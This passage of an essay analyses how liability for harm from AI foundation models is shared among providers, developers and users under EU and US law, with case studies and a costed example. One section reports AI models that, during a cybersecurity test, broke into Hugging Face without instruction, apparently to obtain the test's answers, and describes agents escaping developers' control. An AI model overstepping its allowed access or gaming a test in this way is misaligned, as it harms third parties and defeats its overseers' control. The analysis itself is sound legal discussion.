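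The Commission's guidelines reduce the uncertainty for most fine-tuners, who can get a quick answer from the one-third rule, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. Firms also can't easily plan around a definition of high risk that the Commission was still consulting on in 2026.

Campaigners think the EU trusts providers too much. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

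The Commission's cautious start is defensible because it needs evidence that will survive a challenge in court. But the campaigners are right about verification. Nobody outside a company can measure exactly how much computation it used, and a provider just below the threshold has a reason to count in a way that keeps it there. The Commission can test a model itself, but testing every new release would take more specialists than governments can easily hire.

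Much of the Act relies on providers telling downstream firms about their models, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure alone doesn't solve the problem of responsibility being split among many firms. AI agents make this problem harder because they widen the gaps in what each firm knows. Suppose the hiring tool becomes an agent that searches for candidates, reads their websites and writes to them. The model provider can document the model and the toolmaker can document its instructions, but neither will have a description of the websites the agent visits. They would need to share records of what the agent did after deployment, but the documents that model providers must give their customers cover only what the model is and how they made it.

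## Who pays when a product built on someone else's model causes harm

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, so a person harmed by an AI product has to bring a separate claim for compensation. In 2021 the Stanford researchers left open how liability would be divided among a foundation model's users, application developers and the model provider. American courts have begun to consider the question, and new European rules apply from 9 December 2026.

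### Three grounds for a claim

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did not meet it, and caused the damage as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A firm is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Suppose a maker of hospital software could test a model update for $20,000, and skipping the test creates a 1% chance of an injury costing $4 million. The expected harm is $40,000, so the firm should run the test.

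The harm must also be foreseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requirement concerns the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, so a claim can still succeed when the AI's behaviour was unpredictable. A firm that knows AI agents sometimes delete files can't defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted which file an agent would delete.

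Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. In many US states, though, a claimant who says a product's design is defective must show that a safer design was feasible, which is close to an argument about reasonable care.

The maker of a component can be liable if the component itself is defective. Under a widely used American rule, the maker can also be liable for a sound component if it took a substantial part in building that component into the product and this made the product defective. Otherwise, a company that sells valves or sheet steel isn't liable for what its customers design. Model providers would like courts to treat them the same way.

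### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the old rules, though a substantial update can make one count as a new product.

EU law now counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and its recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The recitals mention systems, not models, but a foundation model inside a medical assistant should qualify as a "component", which can be any intangible item that a manufacturer builds into a product. An injured person can claim the full amount from the maker of the product, the maker of the defective component, or both. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or representative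 in the EU is also liable.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't qualify for compensation on their own. An older applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool therefore gets no compensation under the Directive and must rely on discrimination law.

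A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer. Where safety law sets no threshold for substantial modification, a change qualifies if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker had not foreseen, and also makes the product riskier or creates a new hazard. Removing a model's safety training could meet this test, although the AI Act's one-third rule for computation does not cover it. The firm can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product that its changes did not affect.

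Claimants often can't see how an AI product works, so the Directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When a case is too technically complex to prove in the usual way, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

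Postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties weakens one of these aids, because a claimant can't use a breach of those duties to establish a defect until they take effect. Other safety rules, such as those for medical devices, already apply.

Manufacturers keep several defences. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the fault came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions. A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for foundation models, whose developers often discover abilities and flaws only after release. But a company can't avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update under its control or the lack of a safety update it could have supplied.

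Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A firm that builds such software into a product it sells is then liable for the software's defects, and the injured person can't claim compensation from the original developer. It is less clear whether the exemption covers open weights from a company like Moonshot, which gives away a model but also sells access to it.

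### A patchwork of national laws

A directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, as of late summer 2026, three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished doing so. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress.

The German parliament has since joined them. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gives 8 October as the date of the vote, and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the law had passed. That makes at least four countries, and probably more, since Slovakia and the Netherlands were also close to adoption. Austria was late, and its government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*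 (Januschewsky, 2026).

In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person can't invoke the Directive itself against a company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to sue the government for the delay. Some national differences will remain even after every country has implemented the Directive. Finland, for example, doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but Germany generally does.

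In 2022, the European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people whose claims depend on proving fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's failure to follow the rules had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal means that some of the people whom the product rules leave out will not get this help. One of the Commission's examples was a job applicant who suffers discrimination from an AI recruitment tool.

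### Google as an alleged component supplier

The American case that came closest to testing a model supplier's liability concerned the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida. He killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed language models at Google before starting the company, and Google had since rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

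In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer, because Garcia had alleged that Google played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. The judge did not decide whether this was true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so neither a jury nor an appeals court considered whether Google was liable as a component manufacturer.

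Google's ties to Character Technologies were unusually close. A provider that only sells access to a model could argue that it had no part in designing its customer's product. But providers often do more than sell access. OpenAI, for example, worked with the job site Indeed to fine-tune the model behind Indeed's messages. Under the rule in Garcia's case, such help could count against a provider, which might discourage providers from helping customers adapt a model safely.

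### Workday and the employer's agent

A case about hiring software tests whether a rejected applicant can sue the software's maker as well as the employer. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs.

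American discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday employed none of these applicants. But in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly let its software do part of their work of rejecting and selecting people. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. According to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, in June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there.

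More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminated.

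Workday's argument could be right about individual applicants, since an employer may have switched the features off. But a complicated supply chain can also protect a company in this way. If every customer's set-up is different, applicants may have to sue one by one, and few will do so over a single rejection. The agency theory may also not apply to companies further upstream. A provider whose model is built into Workday's software could argue that employers had delegated nothing to it.

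### When no customer chose the act

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running. Nobody had told the models to attack another company. The incident involved no customer and no product built by a downstream developer.

Hugging Face could not claim under the European product rules, because only natural persons can. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, but the rules cover the destruction or corruption of data, not access alone. Even if a private person had suffered damage that the rules cover, OpenAI could still argue that it had never put the models on the market or into service. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, but "putting into service" means a first commercial use in the EU, and an internal research test may not qualify.

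Negligence fits the facts better. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to break into computers, so it could foresee that they might break into the wrong ones. Courts sometimes excuse a careless party when another person's deliberate act caused the harm, but a model is not a legal person, and OpenAI would struggle to shift the blame to it. The amount of compensation is less certain, because many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which could include much of the cost of investigating a break-in. Victims can also sue under the federal hacking law, but it requires intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention would count.

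On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint, summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

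OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the claims.

The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants could owe up to $400,000 in total penalties. The total could be far larger if it counted misleading statements separately. In a 2022 case against Johnson & Johnson, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties that the trial judge had calculated this way. But penalties go to the government, so a victory for California would not necessarily compensate Hugging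 Face.

The question becomes harder when an agent does the same thing while working for a customer. Reed and colleagues distinguish between the goal, which the user sets, and the means, which the agent chooses. A company that asks an agent to find sales leads hasn't asked it to break into a rival's database, but the company can still be liable for careless supervision and can't simply blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and made the airline compensate a passenger. According to the European recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for any resulting harm.

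### How contracts move the cost

Injured people usually have no contract with the model provider, but the firms along the supply chain do, and they use those contracts to decide who finally pays. A disclaimer excludes certain promises, for instance by offering the model "as is". A cap limits what one firm can recover from another, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Providers commonly ask customers to indemnify them against claims over the customers' own products.

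Some indemnities protect the customer instead. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. Worries about copyright stopped many companies from buying, and the providers know what they trained on. They have been much less willing to cover injuries, which depend on what the customer builds.

Under the European rules, no contract can limit what a company owes the injured person, but companies can agree among themselves how to divide the cost. The Directive's one special protection for small firms lets a small company that supplies a software component get the manufacturer to promise not to recover compensation from it. In AI, the small firm is more often the buyer and the large company the supplier, so this protection doesn't help it. The small buyer might argue that the Directive allows such promises only in favour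 of small suppliers, so a large provider can't demand one. That reading is uncertain, because the Directive leaves claims between companies largely to national law.

Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts state who is responsible for safety updates and entitle them to the information they would need to defend a claim. This is sensible, but small firms have little power to negotiate and may not be able to buy enough insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

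### One patient's claim under both systems

Suppose a small firm sells hospitals an assistant that summarises patients' records, built on a large provider's hosted model. The provider updates the model, and a summary then leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor relies on the summary, and the patient suffers a lasting injury that costs €500,000 (or $500,000 in the American version of the example).

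In an EU country that has adopted the new rules, the patient sues the firm and the provider. She can ask the court to order both to disclose their records and tests. If the case is still too complex to prove fully, she only needs to show that a defect probably caused her injury. The provider can argue that the firm should have designed the assistant to check for allergies separately. If that fails and the court finds the model defective, each company is liable for the full amount. The doctor's mistake doesn't reduce that amount, though she could also sue the hospital for negligence.

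In the United States, she would probably sue the hospital as well. American courts give plaintiffs broad access to a defendant's documents, so evidence may be easier to get than in Europe. But she would have to persuade the court that the assistant is a product, that it had a design defect, and that the provider supplied a defective component or helped to integrate it. If she succeeds and the jury assigns 50% of the blame to the hospital, 30% to the firm and 20% to the provider, each defendant would pay only its own share in some states.

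The table shows who would pay if the small firm could raise only 100,000.

| Who pays | EU, suing the two companies | US state with separate shares |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Not part of this claim | $250,000 |
| Small firm | €100,000 | $100,000 |
| Model provider | €400,000 | $100,000 |
| Patient, uncompensated | €0 | $50,000 |

The European result holds only if the court finds the model itself defective. If only the firm's design was at fault, the provider owes nothing, and the patient must recover the other €400,000 from the hospital or go without it. The Directive allows governments to set up compensation funds for such cases but doesn't require them to.

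The firm's contract with the provider matters more when the firm has good insurance. Suppose the firm pays the patient the full €500,000 and then tries to recover the money from the provider, whose terms cap claims at a year's fees of €40,000. If the cap is valid, the firm and its insurer bear €460,000 of the cost of a defect in the provider's model. The patient could sue the provider instead, but the provider might then use its indemnity to recover the money from the small firm, which may end up paying until it has no money left.

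### Whether providers should pay without fault

The main objection to strict liability for model providers is that they can't foresee how people will use their models. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. If providers had to pay for every harm, companies that build products on their models would also have less reason to test those products.

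This is a good argument against making providers pay for everything that customers do with a model, but a weaker one against liability for defects in the model itself. A provider that sells to hospitals can foresee that they will use the model to summarise records, even if it has never seen a particular product. It is also the only firm that can correct the model for everyone, and it can spread the cost of compensation among its customers. If it sells 100 trillion tokens at $5 per million, $5 million in compensation adds five cents, or 1%, to the price of a million tokens.

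Strict liability is harder to manage when losses are very large. Compensation of $1 billion would add $10 per million tokens to the same model's price, and a smaller provider might go bankrupt before recovering the money. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for the users of AI agents could deter people from using them if nobody can insure the risk. Providers have a similar problem, because insurers have few past cases to help them estimate how often a model will cause serious harm.

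The European compromise seems better than either extreme. Providers are liable without fault for a defective model, but they can defend themselves by showing that the real fault lay in a customer's design. Lawmakers could improve it by stopping large providers from using liability caps and indemnities to pass the cost of their own models' defects to small customers. For the largest risks, they could require providers to carry insurance, as many countries do for nuclear plants. The insurance would also cover harm from models still being tested, as long as the law didn't make payment depend on the model having been sold.
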